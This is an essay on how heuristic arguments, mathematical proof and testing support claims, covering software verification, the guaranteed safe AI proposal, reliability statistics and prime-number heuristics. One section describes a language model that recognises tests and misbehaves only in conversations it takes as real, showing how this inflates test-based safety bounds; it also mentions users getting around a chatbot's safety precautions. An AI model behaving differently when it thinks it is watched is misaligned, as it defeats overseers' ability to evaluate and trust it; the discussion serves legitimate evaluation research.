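# Heuristic arguments, mathematical proof and empirical demonstration as grounds for decisions about AI

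## Three ways of supporting a claim

A heuristic argument makes a conclusion more plausible without proving it or testing it directly. Mathematicians use such arguments to decide which conjectures to try to prove, and engineers use them to choose between designs that nobody has built. Decisions about artificial intelligence also rely heavily on them, because many concern systems that do not exist yet. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. In the early 2010s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that his CogPrime design could lead to AGI. He also disputed the claim that AGI built without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race, a claim he attributed to the Singularity Institute, a research non-profit. Neither side had a proof or a working AGI to support its position.

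### One claim, supported three ways

Consider the claim that a program will never exceed its memory limit of 100 megabytes. The program receives messages over a network, keeps each one in memory until it has been processed, and then deletes it.

A proof derives a conclusion that must be true if the stated assumptions are true. Suppose the program refuses any message larger than 50 kilobytes, refuses all new messages while it holds 1,000 of them, and uses at most 20 megabytes for everything else. Then the messages take up at most 50 megabytes and the program uses at most 70 in total, so it stays within its memory limit whatever arrives. Proving this requires checking every instruction that allocates memory and showing that the bounds hold each time it runs. The proof applies to the program as its code defines it, but does not show that a physical machine will behave that way.

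In an empirical demonstration, people show that something holds by building or observing it and recording what happens under stated conditions. Engineers might run the program for thirty days at 100 messages a second, about 260 million messages in all, and record a peak of 31 megabytes. That establishes what happened in those thirty days, but the claim is that the program will never exceed the limit, and nobody has observed the days still to come. A single run over the limit, however, would refute the claim.

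An engineer could make a heuristic argument for the claim without reading the code or running it. The engineer knows that 100 messages arrive each second and that each takes about two thousandths of a second to process, so the program is busy only a fifth of the time and a backlog should rarely grow beyond a handful of messages. Filling the 80 megabytes left over for messages would take 1,600 of the largest ones at once, which is extremely improbable if the senders act independently of one another. This is a good reason to expect the claim to be true, but the argument can easily fail even if every figure in it is correct. After a power cut, for example, all the senders might reconnect in the same second and resend everything they had saved, so they would no longer be acting independently.

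The engineer has relied on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated in the absence of any information about how they are related. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the resulting estimates as defeasible, meaning that a new consideration can overturn them. It also distinguishes this kind of reasoning from experiment. An experimenter relies on having watched many cases go the same way, whereas the engineer has a reason why the answer should come out as it does, unless there is some structure the engineer has missed. A computer would also have to handle heuristic arguments differently from proofs. A proof checker reports that a claim is proved, that it is disproved, or that it has no valid proof either way, and one valid proof settles the question. A program for weighing heuristic arguments would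 have to output a probability every time, even before it had received any argument, and it would have to combine arguments on opposite sides. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) studies a case similar to the memory limit, in which a circuit of logical operations outputs 1 whatever its input. Neyman informally requires that for any such circuit there should be an argument that makes this behaviour seem plausible, even when no proof is available.

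The mathematician George Pólya recognised only two kinds of reasoning, demonstrative and plausible, in the preface to *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, the first volume of *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). He classed the physicist's experimental evidence as plausible, along with the lawyer's circumstantial evidence and the economist's statistics. His division puts the thirty-day test and the engineer's argument in the same category, which is right when they are used to support "never". They are still worth distinguishing because the test ran the program itself, and so might have exposed a defect that nobody had thought of, which the engineer's argument could not have done.

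### Other meanings of "heuristic"

The adjective "heuristic" originally meant "serving to discover", as Pólya notes in *How to Solve It* (1945), and has since also come to describe several things that are not arguments.

A heuristic in everyday speech is a rule of thumb, such as "give a program twice the memory you think it needs". Such a rule can be a good or a bad policy, but it is not a reason to believe anything about a particular program. In computing, heuristic search looks for a solution without trying every possibility. A route planner, for example, might first explore the roads that lead towards the destination. Mathematicians can sometimes prove theorems about such procedures. The search method A*, for instance, always finds a shortest route, provided that its estimates of the remaining distance are never too high. Whether a program uses heuristics therefore does not determine whether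 a claim about it is supported by a proof or only by a heuristic argument. Neyman likewise distinguishes the large literature on heuristic algorithms for logical puzzles from the attempt to say how arguments should change an estimate.

Intuition is harder to separate from argument, because it does support beliefs. It is a judgement whose holder cannot fully state the reasons for it. Pólya compared the expert problem-solver to a hunter who reads tracks that a novice cannot see. The hunter is sometimes wrong but must be right on average to make a living. Pólya advised following an inspiration "with a grain of doubt". An engineer who says only that the program "looks fine" is reporting an intuition. An engineer who cites the arrival rate and the processing time has given an argument, because a colleague can check those figures and ask about power cuts. Intuition and argument are often mixed,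 since the engineer may rely on intuition to judge that the figures matter.

In *Is it plausible?*, Mazur (2012) reserves "heuristic" for methods that help to come up with a statement as well as to support it, so he classes checking a conjecture's consequences as largely non-heuristic. Under this section's definition, however, such checking does yield a heuristic argument for the conjecture.

### Pólya's patterns of plausible inference

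Pólya's 1954 volumes collect common patterns of plausible reasoning. In the basic pattern, A implies B and B is true, so A becomes more credible. This resembles affirming the consequent, the fallacy of treating "A implies B" as if it meant "B implies A", but Pólya's pattern avoids the fallacy because it allows that A may still be false.

Mazur retells one of Pólya's examples. Leonhard Euler conjectured that every number of the form 3 + 8n is a square plus twice a prime: 11 is 1 + 2·5, 19 is 9 + 2·5, 27 is 1 + 2·13. He had no proof, but he could show that if the conjecture was true, then every whole number is a sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). Euler already believed this, so the conjecture became more believable. Gauss proved the statement about triangular numbers in 1796. That didn't settle the conjecture, which was still open when Mazur wrote in 2012, because a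 consequence of a conjecture can be true for other reasons.

The other patterns vary the relation between A and B, or the kind of consequence that somebody has checked.

| What one knows | Effect on A | Why this is not entailment |
|---|---|---|
| A implies B, and B is true | More credible | B may be true for some other reason |
| A implies B, B was very improbable in itself, and B is true | Very much more credible | Improbable things do happen without A |
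| A implies a new consequence very unlike those already checked, and it is true | Much more credible | A may have a false consequence that nobody has checked |
| A is analogous to B, and B is true | More credible | A and B may differ in the respect that matters |
| B implies A, and B is false | Less credible | A may be true on other grounds |
| A is incompatible with B, and B is false | More credible | A and B may both be false |

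Pólya observes that the premises of a valid deduction are the whole basis of its conclusion, so anyone who accepts them must accept it. A plausible inference also rests on things its premises don't state. Pólya's example is Columbus's crew, who knew that ships approaching land often meet birds, and then saw birds. They reasonably became more confident that land was near, but how much more depended on each man's experience and on reasons he may never have put into words. Pólya compares such a conclusion to a force, because the premises determine its direction but not its magnitude.

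Confirming a consequence of a conjecture does not always make the conjecture more credible. Mazur points out that proving a special case sometimes counts against a conjecture, if the proof breaks down in the general case for a reason that suggests the conjecture may fail there. A consequence may also carry no information. In the blog post *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau imagine someone who knows that trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays, and who finds that they do so today. This is no evidence that today is Monday if the trains run every 15 minutes on every other day too.

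### How much more credible: Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability theory, puts a number on the gain. It needs a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before taking a particular argument or piece of evidence into account. It also needs a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

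posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1:3 are a probability of 25%. In a medical example from Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016), one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive result raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

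The rule accounts for Pólya's basic pattern and for the trains. If A implies B, then B has probability 1 when A is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability of B when A is false, which is never less than 1. If B would be surprising without A, the ratio is large, as in the second row of the table. If B would happen anyway, the ratio is exactly 1 and B does not support A, as with the trains. The ratio therefore depends on how poorly the alternatives to A predict B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the central idea of the Bayesian approach is that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

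In the memory limit example, suppose an engineer starts with a 10% probability that the program will stay within its limit, because most programs of this sort run out of memory sooner or later. The engineer then hears the argument from message traffic, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. The same calculation can be done with 1,000 such programs, of which 100 stay within their limits for good and 900 do not. If an equally good traffic argument is available for 60 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, then 60 of the 240 programs with such an argument, or 25%, stay within their limits.

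Next the engineer learns that the team's earlier programs have all stayed within their limits. Suppose this track-record argument also has a ratio of 3 and is independent of the traffic argument, meaning that its ratio is still 3 for someone who already knows about the traffic. The odds then go from 3:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. Among the 240 programs, the track-record argument would apply to 36 of the 60 sound ones and 36 of the 180 others.

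If a colleague had instead repeated the traffic argument in different words, the engineer should have stayed at 25%. All 240 programs that have the argument also have the paraphrase, so hearing it rules none of them out, and its ratio is 1. Christiano and colleagues similarly require that, under any acceptable method of weighing arguments, repeating or rearranging them must not change the estimate. This is one of six properties they list, and in 2022 they knew of no method that had all six. In practice, repetition is hard to notice, since two articles that rely on the same premise can look like two arguments. Many arguments repeat earlier ones only in part. If the later argument shares some of its grounds with the earlier one and has a ratio of only 1.5 once those are taken into account, the engineer ends at about 33%.

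The traffic argument gives an engineer who already knew the figures no new observations, only a conclusion that follows from them. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from what they know, and who would therefore learn nothing from any argument. Real people do learn from arguments, and Corfield (2001) contends that some forms of Bayesianism can be made to work even in mathematics, where there is often nothing else to learn from. In practice, an ordinary reader can ask how much more often they would meet an argument this good for a true claim than for a false one.

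The example assumed an answer of 3, but real arguments come without a number, so somebody has to judge how strong they are, including how easily a clever person could have made an equally good case for something false. The person who finds such an argument may also be unable to pass on all of its force, because some of it may lie in the part of the basis that Pólya called invisible. Even a known probability doesn't settle what a heuristic argument justifies doing, because that also depends on what happens if the conclusion is false. A 25% chance that a program will never run out of memory may be enough for a weekend experiment, but it would be far too low for a pacemaker.

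## What proof and testing establish about a real machine

The owner of the message program wants to know whether the machine in the server room will run out of memory next year. To answer that from the proof, the owner must assume that the machine does what the code prescribes, and to answer it from the thirty-day test, that next year will resemble those thirty days. Neither assumption follows from the proof or the test, and often the only support for it is a heuristic argument.

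### Between the proof and the machine

A proof about a program concerns an abstract machine, a mathematical description of what the hardware should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* notes that an abstract machine cannot overheat or explode. In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) based a general objection on this difference between abstract and physical machines. He argued that deduction can establish facts about algorithms because they are logical structures, whereas programs are causal models of those structures. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, guarantee with complete reliability how a program will perform.

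Researchers in the field sent the same journal an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, objecting that nobody had set out to provide an absolute guarantee. Their reply is compatible with Fetzer's conclusion, because even if no deduction can make a physical event certain, a proof may still make failures much rarer. Only experience with verified programs can show how much rarer. Verified systems have had some failures of the kind Fetzer had in mind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

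Goertzel ran into the same difficulty in a 2010 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, when he asked what "provably" safe AGI could mean. He suggested that it might mean an AGI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He left open whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Singularity Institute itself. The choice matters because the two might accept very different assumptions. He also worried that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. This seems the lesser problem. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is accurate within known domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside them. They concede that even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans, for example, depends on facts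 about human cells that people must learn by observation.

Even on perfect hardware, a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. The message program's specification was "never exceed 100 megabytes", and the program met it partly by refusing new messages whenever it held 1,000. If the messages were customer orders, the owner might have preferred a crash, because someone would have noticed it.

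The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that no proof can close this gap. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. For a real system, that step is large. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of an operating system filled volumes that nobody believed to be complete. Programmers also revise the specification when the program fails, and revise the program when it departs from the specification. The two are then no longer independent checks on each other, and a proof can still succeed when both contain the same misunderstanding.

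De Millo and colleagues added that a proof can make a failure worse. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. If an assumption behind such a proof is false, the program has nothing to limit the damage.

Their main argument has lasted less well. They held that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use it, and that nobody would ever read the 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also thought that an automatic verifier would always return "NOT VERIFIED" for any real program. But people don't have to read such a proof if they can trust the program that checks it, and Dalrymple and colleagues put the length of such a checker at a few hundred lines. Researchers have since verified an operating-system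 kernel and a compiler. In a note on his *Letter to the Editor* about the 1979 paper, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport complains that the paper offered a choice between engineering that ignores verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. None of this affects the point about the informal step, because a machine can check that a program meets a specification but not that the specification captures what its author meant.

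### What random testing found in a verified compiler

Proofs also cover only part of the software. A compiler translates a program's text into instructions for a processor, so anyone who proves a property of the text relies on the compiler to preserve that property. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing how reliable compilers are for C, the language of most operating systems and much safety-critical software.

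Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each perform a computation and print a checksum of the result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the outputs and compared the checksums. If two compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong, and with three or more a majority vote usually showed which. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined and 52 where the compiler may choose between several behaviours, and a program that depended on any of these could produce different checksums even if every compiler was correct. Much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code is for avoiding these operations.

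Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used free compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the result was true.

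One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developers had proved large parts of it correct. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which reads the program text and which the proof did not cover. Two more came from the specification of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because the proof was valid for the processor as described and the description omitted that limit. The harm was small here because the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

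Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, the stage where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. It found them in that stage of every other compiler it tested, and 49 of the 79 bugs it found in GCC were there. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent testing the development version of CompCert had turned up no wrong-code errors. The study is good evidence that proof works where people apply it, and that the remaining errors are concentrated at the boundaries of what they proved. But the testing had limits too. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so its results are little evidence of how reliably CompCert compiles those.

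### Guaranteed safe AI

CompCert's main developer responded to some of the bugs by extending the proof over more of the front end. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose to extend proof much further, to the effects of an AI system on the world around it. They call the approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain about this;
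- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate, open to checking by others, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own components. The specification would be a set of rules ranked by importance. While the car drove, a monitor would check that conditions still matched the world model. If they did not, the monitor would switch control to a simpler backup system with a smaller set of rules.

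The guarantee need not be absolute. Critics have taken the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero, and Martinez Suñe replied to one of them that it aims at a bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps relative to that model will then be safe in reality with probability at least

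(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. Somebody has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, or argue for a value, because the proof doesn't establish it.

Most of the objections are about whether anyone could build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson writes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could gather good enough data on the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals that need proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

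Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection and gave three answers. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate prediction is possible. Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

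The last answer seems right, but it defends world models in general and gives no reason to expect a strong guarantee from any particular one. The answer about dangerous AI is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that accurate predictions could exist, perhaps spread across billions of numbers in a neural network, whereas the proposal ideally needs a model that people can read and audit. The paper acknowledges that accuracy and readability may conflict for models of human behaviour. It suggests having the world model list a set of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. But if the set includes every way a person might respond to advice, it includes someone reacting to harmless advice by hurting somebody, and no adviser can meet the requirement. If people leave such reactions out, they must again judge what is likely.

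Specifications raise a similar problem. "Never give harmful advice" has no accepted formal definition, and a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. Goertzel argued in 2010 that nobody knows how to turn everyday ideas of safety into a precise goal for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help people to write and criticise specifications. The first reply is a fair comparison between approaches, but it does not help somebody decide whether a proof relative to a doubtful specification is a good reason to switch a system on.

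The proposal has held up best in its prediction about the work of proof. In 2024, verifying even simple properties of ordinary software took scarce experts a great deal of work, and Dalrymple and colleagues predicted that AI would take over much of it. AI systems now write long computer-checked proofs in mathematics, so the prediction looks sound. As proofs become easier to produce, the proposal's other two parts, the world model and the specification, matter more, because a better verifier doesn't make either of them more accurate.

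The argument continued in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which presents the approach as a way to handle AI systems that people may no longer be able to deal with directly, because the systems could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter on the post asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, or write a sound model of that psychology. In another exchange, one participant called it "risible" to think that useful models of this sort were feasible, though a second thought that AI could really help to secure software. Supporters pointed out that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA, a British government research agency, would test the idea.

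Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of using AI to produce verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. The two sides therefore agree to some extent on narrower uses. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It could plausibly be proved that a synthesiser rejects a fixed list of sequences, but proving that it rejects everything dangerous would require knowledge of biology that Hatfield-Dodds says nobody has.

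### What a clean run of tests rules out

Testing avoids the problem of describing the machine because the tester runs the machine itself. What testing can establish depends on the number of trials and how they relate to later use.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes can ask how large p could be before such a run became unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

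(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would have at most about a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which also depends on the prior.

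| True failure rate per trial | Chance of no failures in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% |

A perfect system always has a clean run, so the clean run is 20 times more probable for a perfect system than for one that fails once in 1,000 trials, a large likelihood ratio. For a system that fails once in 10,000 trials, the ratio is only about 1.35, so somebody who suspected such a fault should still suspect it.

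The number of independent trials may also be smaller than it seems. Messages that arrive together share the day's conditions, so the 260 million messages in the thirty-day test are not independent trials, and treating them as such would give a misleadingly tiny bound on the failure rate. If the danger is the rush of messages after a power cut, the test amounts to about thirty trials, one for each day, and under the rule the failure rate could still be nearly 10% a day.

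For some purposes, no feasible number of trials is enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software for uses such as aircraft control, which may be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

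The two researchers, who worked at NASA, also looked at ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

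Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version independently fails on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, coincident failures were far more common than independence predicts. Csmith's majority vote relied on the same assumption, and there it seems to have held, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. Nobody could confirm independence at the level of reliability that aircraft need. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and failed together once in ten million hours, joint failures would be about a thousand times as frequent as independence implies, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

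Butler and Finelli concluded that at these levels people have to use heuristic arguments, either extrapolation or reasoning that no experiment supports, to choose between methods of making software reliable. Other specialists accept the limit on testing too. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

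### When the system can recognise a test

The number of trials is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for flight computers. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a flight computer, but a company can run many copies of an AI model at once. With a million copies, the 1.14 million years of testing would take a little over one year. Somebody would still have to judge all the results, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

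That resemblance can break down in several ways. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help. Human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, so the old record no longer applies. They also recall that GPT-4-era ChatGPT models were examined in detail for OpenAI over several months, yet users found ways around the safety precautions within a day of release. The users were trying to make the system fail, and they tried things that the testers had not.

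A harder problem arises if the system can tell a test from real use. It could then behave well whenever it detected features peculiar to tests, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any purely empirical evaluation can easily rule this out. Since 2025, testers have seen language models write during an evaluation that the situation looks like a test. Such remarks undermine the assumption that the trials are representative, although they do not show that a model would behave differently outside a test.

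Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 conversations that it classes as real, and never in those that it classes as tests. Testers hold 3,000 conversations with it, and it mistakes only 3 of them for real ones. There is about a 97% chance that the testers see no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, they would then put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but users would meet a rate of 1 in 100. If the model had mistaken 300 of the tests for real conversations, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would have been only 5%. More generally, if a fraction u of n tests pass for real use and are otherwise representative, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is 3/(un) rather than 3/n.

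Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic, which raises u, but they also need to know what u is. They can't infer it from clean results, because a safe model produces those whatever u is, and an unsafe model produces them when u is small. Counting how often a model says it is in a test isn't enough either, since it may recognise other tests without saying so. Any estimate of u therefore needs evidence from outside the test results, or an argument about what the model is likely to notice.

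### How software became reliable without proof

Most software has neither a proof nor anything like a billion hours of testing behind it, yet people depend on it daily with fairly good results. C.A.R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, asked why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect unreliability to severely limit the size of programs. Professionally written code contained one to ten errors per thousand lines, any of which could in principle have had spectacular effects. But telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines, and of several thousand deaths that an analyst had traced to dependence on computers, only ten or so were due to software errors.

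Part of Hoare's answer is ordinary engineering management. Teams review a design at every stage, and each designer has to persuade colleagues that it will work. Hoare also held that a test checks the methods and people that produced the code more than the code itself. If a team designs severe tests in advance and the program passes them all at the first attempt, it is hard to believe that anything is badly wrong with how the team works. This is a heuristic argument from a sample of results to the process that produced them, and from that process to behaviour nobody has tested. It can justify more confidence than the rule of three alone, but only for people who know the process and have seen it produce good programs.

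Debugging puzzled Hoare more, because removing errors one at a time ought to be futile when so many remain. He conjectured that software errors come in two kinds, those that cause failures almost at once and those that hardly ever cause any. Most people use a program in a few stereotyped ways, so errors of the first kind soon show up and programmers remove them, while the others stay. If users find a hundred new errors a year in a mature system, and each would recur only once in 5,000 years, the system contains roughly half a million of them.

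Programmers also build in safety margins, as bridge builders do. They allocate more memory than they expect to need, check for conditions that should never arise, and design systems to restart quickly after an error. Hoare thought research on proof had also contributed indirectly, by leading to programming languages and habits that make errors less likely and easier to find.

John Regehr, one of the researchers behind Csmith, later returned to the question in a blog post also titled *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He found that full correctness proofs had still not become a mainstream way to improve software, although tools that automatically detect shallow errors had. He was less comfortable about security, where companies release software, patch it as attackers find holes, and tolerate a market in exploits. Attackers look for the rare conditions that ordinary users never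 meet, so errors that Hoare could count as mild become dangerous.

Hoare's explanation also depends on the system being able to tolerate the errors that do cause trouble. A telephone exchange that finds a suspicious record can reset it, and an occasional lost call goes unnoticed. Hoare remarked that nobody could recommend the same technique for air traffic control.

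## Heuristic arguments in mathematics, where they can be checked

Nobody is likely to prove or refute Hoare's conjecture that software errors come in two kinds. Mathematicians, though, often have a heuristic argument for a conjecture decades before somebody settles it, and they can then see whether the argument was right. In number theory, they can also test many such arguments numerically without waiting for a proof.

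### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. When Christiano and colleagues used them as their main example in 2022, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many. A heuristic argument nevertheless predicts the number of pairs below a given limit, and a computer can check the prediction by counting them.

The argument starts from the prime number theorem, which implies that about one integer in ln n is prime near a large number n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, ln n is 13.8, so about one integer in 14 is prime. Any particular number either is prime or is not, but the argument treats "n is prime" as a chance event with probability 1/ln n. If "n + 2 is prime" were an independent event, both would happen with probability 1/(ln n)². The expected number of pairs below N is then roughly

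∫ dt/(ln t)², taken from 2 to N

For N = 1,000,000 this comes to 6,247. The true number is 8,169, so the estimate is almost a quarter too low.

The two events are not in fact independent, because divisibility by small primes connects them. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate has to double. The prime 3 pulls the other way. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, whereas n and n + 2 both avoid it only when n leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. The estimate must therefore be multiplied by 3/4. For any odd prime p the factor is

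(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

which is 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7, and ever closer to 1 after that. All the factors together, including the 2, multiply to about 1.320. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this corrected estimate in 1923.

| Limit N | Assuming independence | Corrected for small primes | True number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| One billion | 2,594,294 | 3,425,308 | 3,424,506 |

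The corrected estimate is 1% too high for pairs below a million and 0.02% too high for pairs below a billion. If the pairs fell at random with the predicted frequency, the count below a million would typically differ from the estimate by about 90. The actual difference is 79.

Nothing in the first calculation showed that its result was a quarter too low, and the same reasoning can produce much larger errors. Applied to n and n + 1, it predicts thousands of pairs of consecutive primes below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many overall. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a probability of this kind covers only the chance that the numbers turn out to be unusual. It leaves out the chance that somebody has overlooked a connection between the events, which is usually the larger concern.

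### Where the random model breaks down

Harald Cramér had generalized the approach in 1936. In his random model of the primes, each integer n above 2 goes into a random set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. A statement is then probably true of the primes if it is true of such a random set with high probability.

Helmut Maier found a limit to Cramér's model in 1985. An interval of length (ln x)³ just above a large number x should contain about (ln x)² primes on average. In the model, chance fluctuations around that number become negligible as x grows, so the ratio of actual to expected primes should approach 1. Maier proved that it does not, because however large x gets, some of these intervals contain too many primes by a small fixed percentage and others too few.

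His proof also relies on small primes. Let P be the product of all primes up to some limit. Just above any multiple of P, the numbers with a small prime factor occur in exactly the same positions as they do just above zero. Over a short stretch, the share of numbers with no small prime factor can be slightly higher or lower than it would be if divisibility by each small prime were an independent event. The same surplus or deficit recurs above every multiple of P, and on average the number of primes there is correspondingly higher or lower. Dependence on small primes changed the twin-prime estimate only by a constant factor, but here it makes the prediction false.

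Christiano and colleagues note that mathematicians usually trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions about the primes, and decide informally which questions those are. This is sensible, but it means that anyone applying the model relies on a judgement that is not part of it.

Algebra can also make a random model's prediction wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that for n of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave a heuristic argument for it in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved it, by replacing the nth powers with a random set of similar density. For fourth powers, there are about N² ways to choose a and b of size around N, and near N⁴ about one number in 4N³ is a fourth power. The expected number of solutions of that size therefore halves each time N doubles, so the expected total is finite and small. For cubes,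 about one number in 3N² near N³ is a cube, so each doubling of N adds about the same expected number of solutions. The random model therefore predicts infinitely many solutions for cubes, but Euler had shown in the eighteenth century that there are none.

### The Mertens conjecture

Computation can mislead as well, and sometimes a heuristic argument does better. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if an odd number. In 1897 Franz Mertens tabulated the running total M(x) = μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(x) up to 10,000 and conjectured that it stays between −√x and √x for all x above 1. By 1979 others had checked this to 7.8 billion. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985.

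Odlyzko and te Riele used a formula that expresses M(x)/√x as a sum of waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. The waves have different frequencies and usually largely cancel. Odlyzko and te Riele computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 decimal places and searched for a place where many of the waves peak together. They proved that the ratio exceeds 1.06 for some x and falls below −1.009 for another, but their proof did not identify either x. Later computations found no counterexample up to 10¹⁶.

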